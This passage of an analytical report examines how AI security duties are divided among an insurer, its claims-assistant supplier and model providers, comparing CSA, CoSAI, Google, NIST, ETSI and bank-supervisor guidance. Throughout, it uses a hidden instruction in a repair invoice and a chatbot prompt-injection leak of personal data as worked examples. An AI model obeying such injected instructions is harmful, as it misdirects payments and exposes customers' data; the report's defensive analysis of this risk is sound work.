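- has an acceptable use policy that covers agents, and trains staff before they use them;
- approves each agent-enabled tool or feature on the basis of a risk assessment;
- monitors use for policy violations and unexpected behaviour;
- requires suppliers to document their products' agent features.

Approving each feature matters because a product can become an agent after the customer buys it. The claims assistant only suggests payments, but the application company might add an option to send them. The insurer should assess that option before anyone turns it on, even though it approved the original product years ago.

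The implementation guidelines for AIS-11 give the customer the same list of measures as every other party. Some suit a customer such as an insurer, including limiting each agent's access by role and data sensitivity. But another measure, isolating the agent while it runs, is a job for the company that hosts it.

TVM-07 requires periodic penetration tests by independent outsiders. For customers, this includes testing how they have configured the AI service and connected it to their own systems. At an insurer, for example, the tester might log in as a junior claims handler and try to make the assistant retrieve files from another department. A supplier's own test could easily miss this kind of weakness because it comes from permissions the insurer granted. TVM-07 doesn't specify how often to test, and the implementation guidelines add only that tests should take place at defined intervals and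 after major system changes.

#### Full logs and private prompts

Logging every prompt conflicts with privacy. LOG-15 calls for logging the content of all inputs, but one of its checks is that the logs leave out sensitive personal information unless the AI function requires it. LOG-08 includes prompts and model responses in the data that organisations should sanitise before storing. A typical prompt in an insurer's claims department contains a name, an injury and perhaps a bank account, so the insurer has to remove much of the text from the prompts it logs.

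Tokenisation solves part of the problem. The insurer replaces each policyholder's name with a code and stores the key elsewhere with restricted access. An investigator could still find the hidden instruction in an invoice and look up the name if necessary.

The Cloud Security Alliance's logging guidelines work less well for staff. To catch misuse, the insurer must be able to connect prompts to the person who typed them. A year of one handler's prompts would show how quickly they work and what they don't know, and might include a question about their own illness or a draft complaint about their manager. The guidelines have customers restrict log access to authorised people and set retention periods. But they have no rule on when a manager may read an employee's prompts, and the insurer could decide that managers are authorised.

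A reasonable compromise would be to log everything, screen it automatically and let a small team open an individual's prompts only after an alert. The screening would miss some misuse. Letting managers browse prompts might catch more of it, but could also push staff towards chatbots on their own phones, where the insurer has no logs.

### Checks written for application providers

Several of the customer's auditing guidelines make little sense for a customer. Under MDS-07, on hardening, the auditor examines "the AP's [application provider's] implementation" of protections. MDS-06, on attack analysis, includes a check for application providers that fine-tune models. MDS-10, on monitoring, has the auditor confirm that the organisation shares what it learns with the AI customers using the application, but the insurer is the AI customer and would have to report to itself.

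This text was probably copied from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which contains nearly the same wording in a context where it fits.

| Control | How the customer's checks compare with the application provider's |
|---|---|
| MDS-01 to MDS-05 | Different; the customer's are mostly about due diligence and contracts |
| MDS-06, attack analysis | Nearly identical; the customer's list makes fine-tuning a separate item |
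| MDS-07 to MDS-10, and MDS-12 | Identical |
| MDS-11, model failure | Identical, except that the application provider has one more check |
| MDS-13, safe file formats | Nearly identical; the application provider's last check has more detail |
| LOG-15 and LOG-16, inputs and outputs | The same first eleven record checks; the customer has seven more of its own in each |

The logging controls are the easiest to fix. One of the eleven borrowed checks for LOG-15 is that the logs feed dashboards for "product improvement", which is irrelevant to an insurer that didn't build the product. The seven added checks suit a customer, and include keeping different business units' logs separate and securely deleting sensitive business content.

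The Model Security controls are a bigger problem because the borrowed checks replace the customer's duties instead of adding to them. A strict auditor could mark the insurer down for lacking output filters that only the application company can install. Another might skip the same checks as irrelevant, so the two audits would not be comparable.

The copying also makes it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice leads to an overpayment. The application company could argue that the insurer shared the job of input filtering, because under MDS-07 the customer's auditor also checks for it. The insurer could reply that the same framework's implementation guidelines mark MDS-07 "Not Applicable" to customers.

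Copying the application provider's checks into the customer's document applies them to every customer, including those that build nothing. The checks are relevant to the many enterprises that build applications themselves. An insurer that connected a hosted model to its own claims system, for example, would need input filters and a plan for model failure. Under AIS-04 of the auditing guidelines, the auditor finds out whether the customer develops applications with AI in them or only consumes services. But an enterprise that builds an application also takes on the application provider's role, so an auditor could use the application provider's guidelines for that work.

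The application provider's own document handles such differences better. For MDS-01 and MDS-02, it has separate checks for companies that only use a model, companies that fine-tune one, and the rare company that trains its own. But it also has a misplaced passage, because its checks for MDS-03, on model documentation, are the signature checks from MDS-09. The insurer's auditor will ask whether the insurer requested model cards from the application company, but the application company's auditor will check signatures under MDS-03.

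Until the Cloud Security Alliance corrects the text, an auditor could treat MDS-06 to MDS-10 and MDS-13 as due diligence, the way the guidelines treat MDS-01. The insurer would then have to show that it had asked the application company about its filters and acted if the answer was poor, but it would not have to filter outputs itself. The auditor could also use the matrix's ownership labels, which assign some controls to the model provider, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*.

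### An audit programme for the insurer

The insurer's auditor would first confirm that the insurer only uses the claims assistant and has not built or fine-tuned any of it, which determines how to treat the borrowed checks. The table sets out the rest of a possible programme. Where a control sets an interval, the table uses it. Intervals marked "suggested" and all the examples of failure are illustrative, because the guidelines contain no pass marks.

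| What the auditor requests | From whom | How often | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment of the insurer's AI use (A&A-02) | Internal audit and the board committee | At least yearly | The insurer has only the application company's audit report |
| Application Assurance Report and the insurer's review of it (STA-15) | Procurement, which gets the report from the application company | Before signing, then yearly | Nobody reviewed the report, or serious gaps have no owner |
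| Model change log and the insurer's response (MDS-01) | Application company, through the insurer's IT department | At every model change (suggested) | The model changed and the insurer didn't consider retesting |
| Accepted statement of responsibilities (STA-02 to STA-07) | Legal and IT security | Yearly and after major service changes | The insurer and the supplier each list a task as the other's |
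| Contract, including audit rights (STA-11, STA-12) | Legal | Yearly and after significant changes | The contract has no right to audit and nobody tried to get one |
| Prompts and outputs for a sample of claims (LOG-15, LOG-16) | IT security and the application company | Yearly sample from continuous logs (suggested) | The insurer can't trace a payment to the assistant's suggestion and the model version |
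| AI tool inventory, network records and expense claims (AIS-06, STA-08) | IT and finance | Every quarter (suggested) | A tool in regular use is missing from the inventory |
| Approvals for agent features (AIS-11) | IT risk team | Before staff use each feature (suggested) | Staff used the feature before anyone assessed it |
| Penetration test of the insurer's setup (TVM-07) | Outside testers | Yearly and after major changes (suggested) | The test left out the assistant, or a serious finding has no plan for a fix |

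Most of the requests go to the insurer's own departments. The auditor usually gets even the supplier's documents from procurement or IT, because the auditor is checking what the insurer did with them.

Suppose the auditor samples fifty paid claims. For 47 of them, the logs record what the assistant read, what it suggested, which model it used and who approved the payment. The logs for the other three, all from the week after a model change, omit the model version. Those gaps matter because that was when the insurer most needed to know whether the new model was suggesting different amounts.

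The auditor then finds in the change log that the application company switched models on a Monday and didn't tell the insurer until that Friday. The application company is responsible for the late notice, but the auditor records a finding against the insurer if the insurer never negotiated a notice period or didn't retest after learning of the change.

The insurer can handle a refusal in much the same way. If the application company won't supply any evidence of adversarial testing, the insurer can record the refusal, assess the risk and have someone with authority accept it. An auditor could reasonably pass the insurer on that basis, even if nobody outside the model provider has ever tested the model.

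## The case for one accountable party per component

Under the AI Controls Matrix, the insurer and the application company can each produce a document that leaves input filtering to the other. CoSAI wants companies to settle such questions before anything goes wrong. Its AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026, divides an AI system into components and assigns exactly one accountable party to each.

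The case rests on how companies behave after a failure. According to CoSAI, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the company renting its service, and the application team blames the model's limits. All three may have a point, so the argument can go on for a long time while nobody has clear authority to contain the damage. If the companies have already agreed who owns each component, the owner of the failed one has to fix it.

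Unclear ownership also causes trouble when nothing has broken. A bank that uses AI for credit decisions needs to show examiners that an authorized person reviewed the model for bias. It can't if everyone assumed someone else had done the review. Shadow AI spreads the same way, when IT, the business units and outside vendors each leave the monitoring to the others.

CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost and had to pay $812.02. In CoSAI's reading, nobody at the airline had been responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise. That may well be right, but the case only weakly supports dividing duties between suppliers, because the dispute was between an airline and its own customer.

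### Five layers and eight personas

CoSAI started from three-layer schemes like Microsoft's. It widened the usage layer to cover regulation and added one layer for information and another for the model's supply chain. The table gives the accountable parties and some of the evidence CoSAI lists for each layer.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Governance, regulation, decisions about how to use AI | The organisation using the AI | AI policy, risk register, training records |
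| Information | Data that goes into and comes out of the system; staff use of outside AI tools | The organisation and the model provider | Privacy assessments, dataset cards, consent records |
| Application | The product built on the model, with its safety systems and data connections | The application developer and the agentic provider | Architecture documents, safety tests |
| Platform | The services that host and run the model | The platform provider and the model provider | SOC 2 reports, guardrail settings |
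| Model provider | Training and supplying the model | The model provider | Model cards, training data documents, red team reports |

Requirements start in the business layer and pass down. If a regulator expects the insurer to validate the models it relies on, the insurer has to translate that expectation into requirements for the application company, which then needs something from the model provider to meet them.

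CoSAI calls its eight roles "personas". Model providers, AI platform providers and application developers roughly match roles in the AI Controls Matrix. The other five are:

- data providers, which supply data for training, testing or running models;
- model serving companies, which run a model and deliver its outputs;
- agentic platform providers, which supply the software that lets agents plan and use tools;
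- AI system governance, meaning the people who set an organisation's rules and track its risks;
- AI system users, who follow those rules and report problems.

At the insurer, the claims handlers are users, and the risk and compliance staff are governance.

The one-party rule applies to the components inside the layers. CoSAI's appendix lists seventeen components and, for each one, marks exactly one party as accountable and the others as responsible, supporting or not involved. The organisation using the AI is accountable for seven, the application developer and the model provider for four each, and the cloud provider for one. The remaining component is data governance for outside AI tools, and the company that runs the tool is accountable for it.

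Suppliers have a large role in the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which says the co-chairs of its two governing bodies come from Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic. Their influence may explain why the buyer has the longest list of responsibilities. But CoSAI also makes the model provider responsible for content filtering and the safety of its model, which a group of suppliers trying to avoid blame would probably have left out.

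These tables omit data providers and model serving companies and merge users and governance into a single "organisation", which reduces the eight personas to five. Some of the marks are hard to follow. The organisation is marked "responsible" for designing and implementing the application, which in the usual meaning of the word would have the insurer doing design work on a product it bought. For fine-tuning, the application developer does the work and the model provider is accountable. If the developer fine-tuned the model on badly chosen claims, the model provider would have to answer for training it may never have seen.

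### What CoSAI asks of providers and customers

A model provider has to supply, at a minimum, model cards, training data documentation, bias evaluations, red team results and a bill of materials. It also has to check the sources and licences of training data, trace each dataset through to the final model, record changes between versions and sign the model cryptographically. Finally, it has to disclose vulnerabilities in the model itself, as software companies do for their code.

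Most of this overlaps with the AI Controls Matrix, but CoSAI is clearer about how the evidence should reach a buyer like the insurer. A company selling finished AI software has to provide whatever evidence applies to its whole stack. The insurer could therefore ask the application company for the model's red team results and bill of materials, and the application company would have to get them from the model provider.

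Like the hardening control in the AI Controls Matrix, the list sets no minimum standard. CoSAI puts the detailed requirements in a separate workbook and says that the compliance controls it mentions illustrate how a party meets its obligations and are not requirements of the framework.

The customer's list is mostly about its own staff:

- **Use policies.** The organisation decides which outside AI services staff may use, what data they may enter, and which uses need approval.
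- **Shadow AI detection.** It watches network traffic for calls to AI services and tracks what departments spend on subscriptions.
- **Usage monitoring.** It checks whether people follow the policy and enforces it.
- **Training and access.** It answers for user training and for who can log in to what.

CoSAI also wants organisations to decide when casual use of a tool has become an enterprise application. It suggests basing the decision on volume, the sensitivity of the data and how much the business depends on the tool. An insurer may need only a policy for one claims handler who polishes emails with a chatbot, but if forty handlers use it to summarise medical reports, the insurer should assess it like any other claims system.

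CoSAI allows thirty days to list AI systems and find gaps in ownership, then ninety to set up a governance committee, update contracts and rehearse incidents. The contract updates are due in the first month of the ninety days. A large bank might manage that, but a mid-sized insurer asking a big supplier to sign a new division of duties could easily wait longer than that for a reply.

### The prompt injection example

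CoSAI tests the scheme on an organisation's customer-facing chatbot, which is connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to bypass the chatbot's guardrails and make it reveal personal data. Four parties are accountable for different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The model's resistance to injected instructions, and a model card that documents its known weaknesses | Model provider |
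| Isolation between the platform's tenants, which limits how far the damage spreads | Cloud or platform provider |
| Guardrails, input checks and access controls that keep the chatbot away from personal data | Application developer |
| Classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot may use, and having a plan for incidents | Deploying organisation |

Naming one accountable party per component is more useful than a general statement that everyone shares responsibility for security. Suppose the investigators find that the organisation had limited the chatbot to each customer's own record, but the application let it read the whole database. The application developer has to fix that. If the organisation had never decided what the chatbot could read, it has to make that decision too. The organisation's responsibility for deciding on access can be separated from the developer's responsibility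 for enforcing it, as long as someone wrote the decision down.

The appendix also divides accountability by type of prompt, which would create difficulty for the insurer. With finished software, the customer is accountable for what users enter, the application developer for the system prompt and the documents the application retrieves, and the model provider for the model's built-in safety prompts.

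If a claims handler uploads the repair invoice with the hidden instruction to the assistant, the invoice is user input and the insurer is accountable for it. If the assistant fetches the same invoice from the claim file, it is a retrieved document and the application company is accountable for it, even though the attack is the same. CoSAI says the accountable party is whoever is responsible for the "state" of the input, but that doesn't settle which party that is, since a claimant wrote the invoice, the insurer stored it and the application put it into the prompt.

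On a managed platform, CoSAI marks retrieved documents as "Shared", with no single party at all.

### Testing the rule against the tables

CoSAI's list of evidence gives two accountable parties for three of the five layers. This can still be consistent with having one accountable party per component, because each layer contains several components. In the platform layer, the cloud provider is accountable for computing infrastructure and the model provider for the model's safety systems. The information layer is divided similarly.

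CoSAI names both the application developer and the agentic provider as accountable for the application layer, but its component table assigns all four application components to the developer. The agentic provider is therefore accountable for a layer in which it owns nothing. CoSAI also gives the two companies "shared accountability" for the most autonomous agents, which is hard to reconcile with having one accountable party per component.

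The table of operating models has a bigger problem. CoSAI adds agent platforms to the three cloud models, and classes ChatGPT as managed software and Amazon's Bedrock as a managed platform. These are the marks for the customer:

| Layer | Managed software | Managed platform | Agent platform | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
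| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

The general pattern is sensible and follows the cloud model. But CoSAI also marks the provider's role in all twenty combinations as "Provider-managed", which it defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. It defines "customer-owned" as the customer having full accountability and the provider offering no default controls. Seven combinations have both marks, so an enterprise running its own model on rented machines would be fully accountable for an application that its cloud provider also owned.

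CoSAI probably meant the provider's marks to cover the part of a layer that the provider supplies. The appendix gives a workable division for the platform layer on rented infrastructure, where the provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer handles the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring. A company writing a contract should copy that division and leave out the summary table.

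Two columns can also apply to one product. With the claims assistant, the insurer is a managed software customer and the application company is a managed platform customer. CoSAI recognises that few enterprise systems fit one operating model and suggests defining the operating model for each component. This takes more work than reading across a row but gives a usable answer.

#### When two safeguards have to fail

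The hidden instruction in the invoice causes the overpayment only if the model obeys it and the application company's filter misses it. CoSAI can name one party accountable for the model and one for the filter, but it can't use the same method to name one party accountable for the overpayment, because that required both failures.

Suppose a thousand claimants hide instructions in their invoices. The model ignores 950 of them, the filter catches 45 of the other fifty, and the remaining five lead to overpayments. If the model provider had promised to resist 95 per cent of attacks and the application company had promised to catch 90 per cent of the rest, both kept their promises even though the insurer lost money five times.

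CoSAI could reply that its rule was never about incidents. It wants people to ask which layer's controls failed and who owns the fix for each, instead of whose fault something was. That is a fair defence where a control has plainly failed, such as when nobody installed the filter. It is less convincing for a model's susceptibility to injection, which is a matter of degree. Unless the parties agree on a threshold, they can still have much the same argument that CoSAI set out to end, with the model provider saying that it documented the weakness in the model card and the application company saying that no filter could have made up for a model that weak.

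The parties could fix this by treating the combined result as a component and giving it an owner, who would answer for how many hidden instructions get through the whole assistant, set a limit and test against it. The application company is the obvious candidate, since it can test the model and its own filter together. CoSAI comes close to this when it makes the application developer accountable for "application safety systems", but it doesn't say whether that includes making up for a weak model.

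Someone also has to lead the response when an incident happens. CoSAI makes the organisation's governance staff responsible for having incident plans, but it doesn't divide up detection, containment and recovery for the chatbot case. Instead, it offers a prompt that readers can give an AI model, with the framework attached, to ask who owns each of these tasks, and two companies could get different answers from the same prompt.

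The framework doesn't define consequences for a party that fails in its duties either. CoSAI leaves those to law, contracts and company policy. The insurer has no contract with the model provider, so even where CoSAI makes that provider accountable, the insurer would have to pursue its complaint through the application company or rely on the law.

### Google's division by who can act

Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, lists 24 safeguards and marks who can implement each one, which is easier than naming a single owner. Only model creators can implement three, all concerning training data, and only model consumers can implement six, most of which concern applications and agents. Both can implement the other fifteen, although four of these apply to consumers only if they store models.

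Google lists three controls for prompt injection: checking inputs, checking outputs, and adversarial training and testing. It marks all three as controls that both the model provider and the customer can implement. Sharing them suits an attack that has to get past two safeguards, because neither company can excuse itself by showing that the other also had a role. But if both do the work badly, Google's marks won't help determine which one is accountable.

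The scheme is of little use to the insurer. Google's *Risks* defines model consumers as those who use models to build AI-powered products, which describes the application company. It gives no separate role to a business that only uses the finished product, and Manral's proposal has the same gap.

Google's two lists also disagree in places. Google says that only model creators can mitigate excessive handling of user data, but it lists just one control for that risk, managing prompts and logs in line with users' consent, and assigns it to application companies as well as model creators. The shared assignment is surely right, because the application company holds the insurer's prompts and logs.

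Google Cloud (2025) has a more practical version for its customers. For each control, it separates the safeguards customers get by default from the services and settings they should consider adding. An enterprise can turn that into a task list without first deciding whether it is a creator or a consumer.

The two approaches share some history. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (September 2025) announced that Google had given its framework's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), where it became the CoSAI Risk Map. CoSAI has since archived the map's old questionnaire, which had only Google's two roles, and now describes seven personas that "define who owns a control". CoSAI's responsibility framework lists eight. Moving from who *can* implement a control to who *owns* it is a large change, and a new label doesn't give a single owner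 to a control that several companies can implement.

### Replies and adoption since May 2026

The most detailed reply, Chuvala's *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), came within weeks and applied the five layers to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Chuvala deploys Claude in his own work and sells consulting on such mappings, so he has reasons to want the framework to succeed.

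The model layer was simple to assign because Anthropic is accountable for the model however a customer reaches it. The platform layer was harder. If an enterprise uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon is accountable for the platform. If it runs its application on Cloudflare, which hosts software, and calls Anthropic directly, there are two platform companies. Chuvala keeps the one-party rule by splitting the activity, making Cloudflare accountable for keeping the application running and Anthropic accountable for the model's availability.

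CoSAI's wording permits splitting, because it states the rule once for each "component" and once for each "activity". Splitting works well for outages, where an engineer can usually tell which service went down. It works less well for the invoice, because splitting the defence into a model and a filter left the five overpayments without an owner. It is always possible to keep the rule by splitting further, but every split creates another boundary where something can go wrong.

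Chuvala's mapping also shows how easily a careful reader can diverge from CoSAI's text. He summarizes the rule as meaning that "shared" is not a valid final answer, though it is the most common mark in CoSAI's table for customers. He also describes Claude on Bedrock as infrastructure, while CoSAI lists Bedrock as a managed platform. Under CoSAI's table, relabeling Bedrock as infrastructure would change the application layer from shared to customer-owned.

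He also always makes the customer accountable for the information layer. For outside AI tools, this seems better than CoSAI's approach, which makes the tool's provider accountable for data governance. A chatbot company can't know that the text a claims handler has pasted is a policyholder's medical report, or that the insurer forbids pasting it.

Others doubt that single ownership should be the aim. *Beyond Shared Responsibility*, theCUBE Research's September 2026 analysis of AI agents, calls for every step and handoff to be named but does not require a single owner for each. Some duties stay shared under an agreed process. For the hidden instruction, the model provider and the application company might agree to share new attacks with each other within a day and retest together. That would probably prevent more overpayments than a longer list of owners, but it depends on the two companies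 cooperating, and the application company may be a very small customer of the provider.

In March, Minard and Mellendorf's *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* (2026) had already called a single owner for AI risk misguided. It was about departments within one enterprise and argued that accountability should be distributed but explicit. CoSAI doesn't really disagree, since it wants an owner for each component and suggests a separate lead for each layer inside the organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance takes the opposite approach for agents. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner" who answers for everything an agent does and can't delegate that accountability. The Agent Owner is therefore accountable for the components' combined result, which has no owner in CoSAI's component tables.

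CoSAI's early proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, had only three parties: customers, service providers and model providers. It listed disputes over ownership among the drawbacks and asked whether the model was too complex to implement.

There is little evidence that companies have adopted the framework. Besides Chuvala's mapping, CoSAI Wizards' *Layer Integration Matrix* is an online tool for exploring the framework, built on draft version 0.7. Chuvala reports that mappings for xAI's Grok Enterprise, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex are planned for the framework's companion site. Those mappings would help buyers, but none of this is evidence that companies have used the framework to settle a real incident faster, which is the main benefit CoSAI claims for it.

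A revision doesn't seem close. The Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Year 2* (2026) lists a working group on the framework, but no new version among its forthcoming publications. It also reports that the Cloud Security Alliance has joined CoSAI's technical steering committee, so the two organizations can now use the committee to work out which of their frameworks should assign the input filter.

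## The case that the deploying organisation owns the risk

CoSAI's component tables do not assign the overpayments caused by hidden instructions to anyone. Guidance for organisations that deploy AI usually assigns that loss to the insurer, because the insurer decided to use the tool.

The argument starts from the customer knowing more than the model provider about how the model will be used. Suppose two insurers buy the same claims assistant. One has a handler check every suggested payment, and the other pays claims under £500 automatically. The same mistake takes a handler a minute to fix at the first insurer but loses the second one money. The model provider doesn't know how each insurer uses the assistant, how their claim files differ from the documents it used for testing, or how many wrong payments each could accept. Only the insurer has all of this information, so only it can decide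 whether the assistant is good enough for the job.

US bank supervisors reason the same way. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), similar models at two banks may carry different risks, and even an accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gives its examiners the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

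As in cloud computing, the insurer can delegate tasks but remains accountable for them. It took the policyholders' premiums and chose to let software influence their payouts. If it could transfer accountability too, it could buy the cheapest assistant available and send every underpaid policyholder to a supplier they had never heard of.

### NIST's guidance for organisations that use AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, leaves most decisions to the organisation managing the risk. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) paraphrases the framework's governance items, under which the organisation matches its effort to its own risk tolerance, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. The framework also calls for policies on risks from third-party software and data, and for contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party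 system fails. The insurer would therefore need another way to pay claims if the assistant went down. The framework doesn't list what a supplier has to hand over.

NIST's control overlays are more specific. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. A discussion draft by NIST (2026) covers predictive AI, and its examples are software that forecasts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants.

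Under control SA-15(01), an organisation sets quality metrics, such as resilience against known attacks, and isn't expected to deploy a model that fails to meet them. NIST assumes the same metrics apply whether the organisation trained the model or bought it from a vendor. In the underlying catalogue's version of this control, the organisation requires the developer to define quality metrics and provide evidence of meeting them. An employer buying a screening tool could therefore demand test results, and the tool would still have to meet the employer's metrics if the vendor refused.

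The draft applies the same principle to threat modelling, which means working out how someone could attack the system. After deployment, the organisation uses automated tools to watch for attempts to poison the model or extract information about it, and it decides which alerts are serious enough to send to staff. It also scans for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant model changes and at intervals it chooses.

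All this gives an employer good grounds for refusing a weak product. But NIST lets each organisation set its own thresholds, so a careless employer can choose metrics that almost any product would meet.

The overlays are also far from finished. NIST planned an overview and four volumes of controls, one of them for AI developers, and hoped to publish the first two drafts by the end of June 2026. As of 20 October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline. The insurer would need the volume on generative AI, which NIST had planned to release after the one on predictive AI. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

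The project's new name comes from a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left its earlier documents unchanged.

NIST's other project for this audience is also a draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, under which an organisation records and monitors the risks from its suppliers and writes security requirements into their contracts. The profile covers three areas that NIST describes as overlapping: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's page for the profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

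### The British code and the ETSI standard

Britain published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, then developed a standard that builds on the code and on earlier British and American guidelines, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The current version, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), has 13 principles and 72 provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

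ETSI's two main parties are developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy one in their own infrastructure or, under contract, for other organisations. The table shows the number of provisions for each party, whether named or clearly implied. In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Provisions containing both words count as requirements in the table.

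| Who has to act | Provisions | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| System operators alone | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Both | 31 | 23 | 8 |
| Others, such as data custodians, or nobody by name | 9 | 7 | 2 |

A few provisions are hard to classify, but classifying them differently wouldn't change the overall pattern. Developers have more duties than operators, so the standard as a whole doesn't support the idea that security is mainly the customer's job. But half of the duties that fall on developers alone are only recommendations, compared with a quarter of those that fall on operators alone.

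The difference matters most in testing. Under provision 5.2.5-2, system operators *shall* test a system before deploying it, with support from developers. Under 5.2.5-3, developers *should* share their own test findings with operators. A developer could withhold its red team results and still meet the standard, but the operator would have to test anyway. Provision 5.2.3-3 also requires operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which is hard to do well without knowing what the developer ran.

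Developers must tell operators about security threats they can't resolve. An outside developer must also give the operator the information needed to explain to users how to use the system and what happens to their data. After release, developers must notify operators of security updates, but giving them early access to a new model version for testing is only a recommendation.

Operators also have to log system and user actions, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse those logs for unexpected behaviour. This is an odd choice, because logs that aren't routinely checked help only after something has gone wrong.

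ETSI's Provision 5.2.3-2 comes closest to the view that the customer owns the risk. An operator may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but it has to justify the decision in writing, for instance by recording that no other supplier existed. It then has to assess the risk, add safeguards and share the written justification with end users.

It isn't clear that our insurer is a system operator. The application company, which built and runs the assistant, looks like both the developer and the operator. The claims handlers are end users. The insurer could argue that it has deployed nothing in its own infrastructure and owes none of the operator's duties, although it decided to use the assistant on real claims. It is safest for the two companies to state in their contract which of them is the operator for each duty.

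### How bank supervisors treat bought-in models

Banks have worked under something like this view for years because they buy many of the models that score borrowers and detect fraud. From 2011, the main US guidance was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

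The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank, or an outside party working for it, validates the product, normally before first use. Validation includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance. The bank then monitors the model and compares its outputs with actual outcomes. If the bank has customised the model, it documents and justifies the changes.

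If a bank buys a model that predicts 2 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, and 3 per cent do, the bank can discover the error without seeing the vendor's code. It can then adjust the model's output or stop using it for that group. This is a large part of why customer ownership of the risk has been workable in banking. It would work less well for the claims assistant. If the assistant leaves an old injury out of its summary of a medical report, there is no later event, like a default, to reveal the error, and the insurer may never find out unless someone rereads the report.

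The 2011 letter told banks to require vendors to provide evidence of how they developed a model and how it performed in tests. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now describe what a bank should understand about a vendor's model, without saying what it should demand from the vendor. The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

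#### Generative AI after SR 26-2

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for this technology through its own risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports dropping a framework that didn't fit large language models but criticises the agencies for not replacing it. The piece predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor these systems.

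*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that bank supervisors had begun raising AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

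The OCC's framework for examiners followed on 4 November and deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a useful example of what a bank might record. Before deployment, and again after any material change, the bank may document:

- what the system is for, and what it is not for;
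- who or what may call on it, and which data and systems it can reach;
- the actions it can take;
- the circumstances that call for human review or suspension.

A bank can write all of this without the vendor's help, because it concerns the bank's own use. The OCC doesn't require any of it, as the word "may" implies. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no new expectations for banks, though it indicates what examiners may look at.

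Older guidance on outsourcing also holds the buyer responsible. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) calls for banks to manage the risk from an outside company throughout the relationship, in proportion to that risk. The agencies also reminded banks that they must operate safely and legally whether they do the work in-house or outsource it, as Banking Exchange's *Third-Party Risk Management “Essential” As More Banks Partner with FinTechs* reported. A bank that buys a chatbot therefore remains responsible for operating safely and legally when it uses the chatbot.

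#### Contract terms in Singapore and at FINOS

In Singapore, an industry consortium called MindForge produced a risk framework for banks' use of generative AI. LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI assessments, has its own version, *MindForge / Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*. It includes the risk that a bank has too little oversight of a model supplier, or too little contractual control over it, to govern model changes or assign liability. The two controls for this risk call for the bank to impose risk management on the supplier's development of the model and to ensure that upgrades are stable and transparent. A large bank might get a small vendor to accept the first control, but few customers could impose anything on the development of a leading general-purpose model.

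LatticeFlow's version is more practical about where a supplier processes data. The bank verifies the location if it can; otherwise, its contracts with model providers and their subcontractors specify the permitted locations and require notice before any change.

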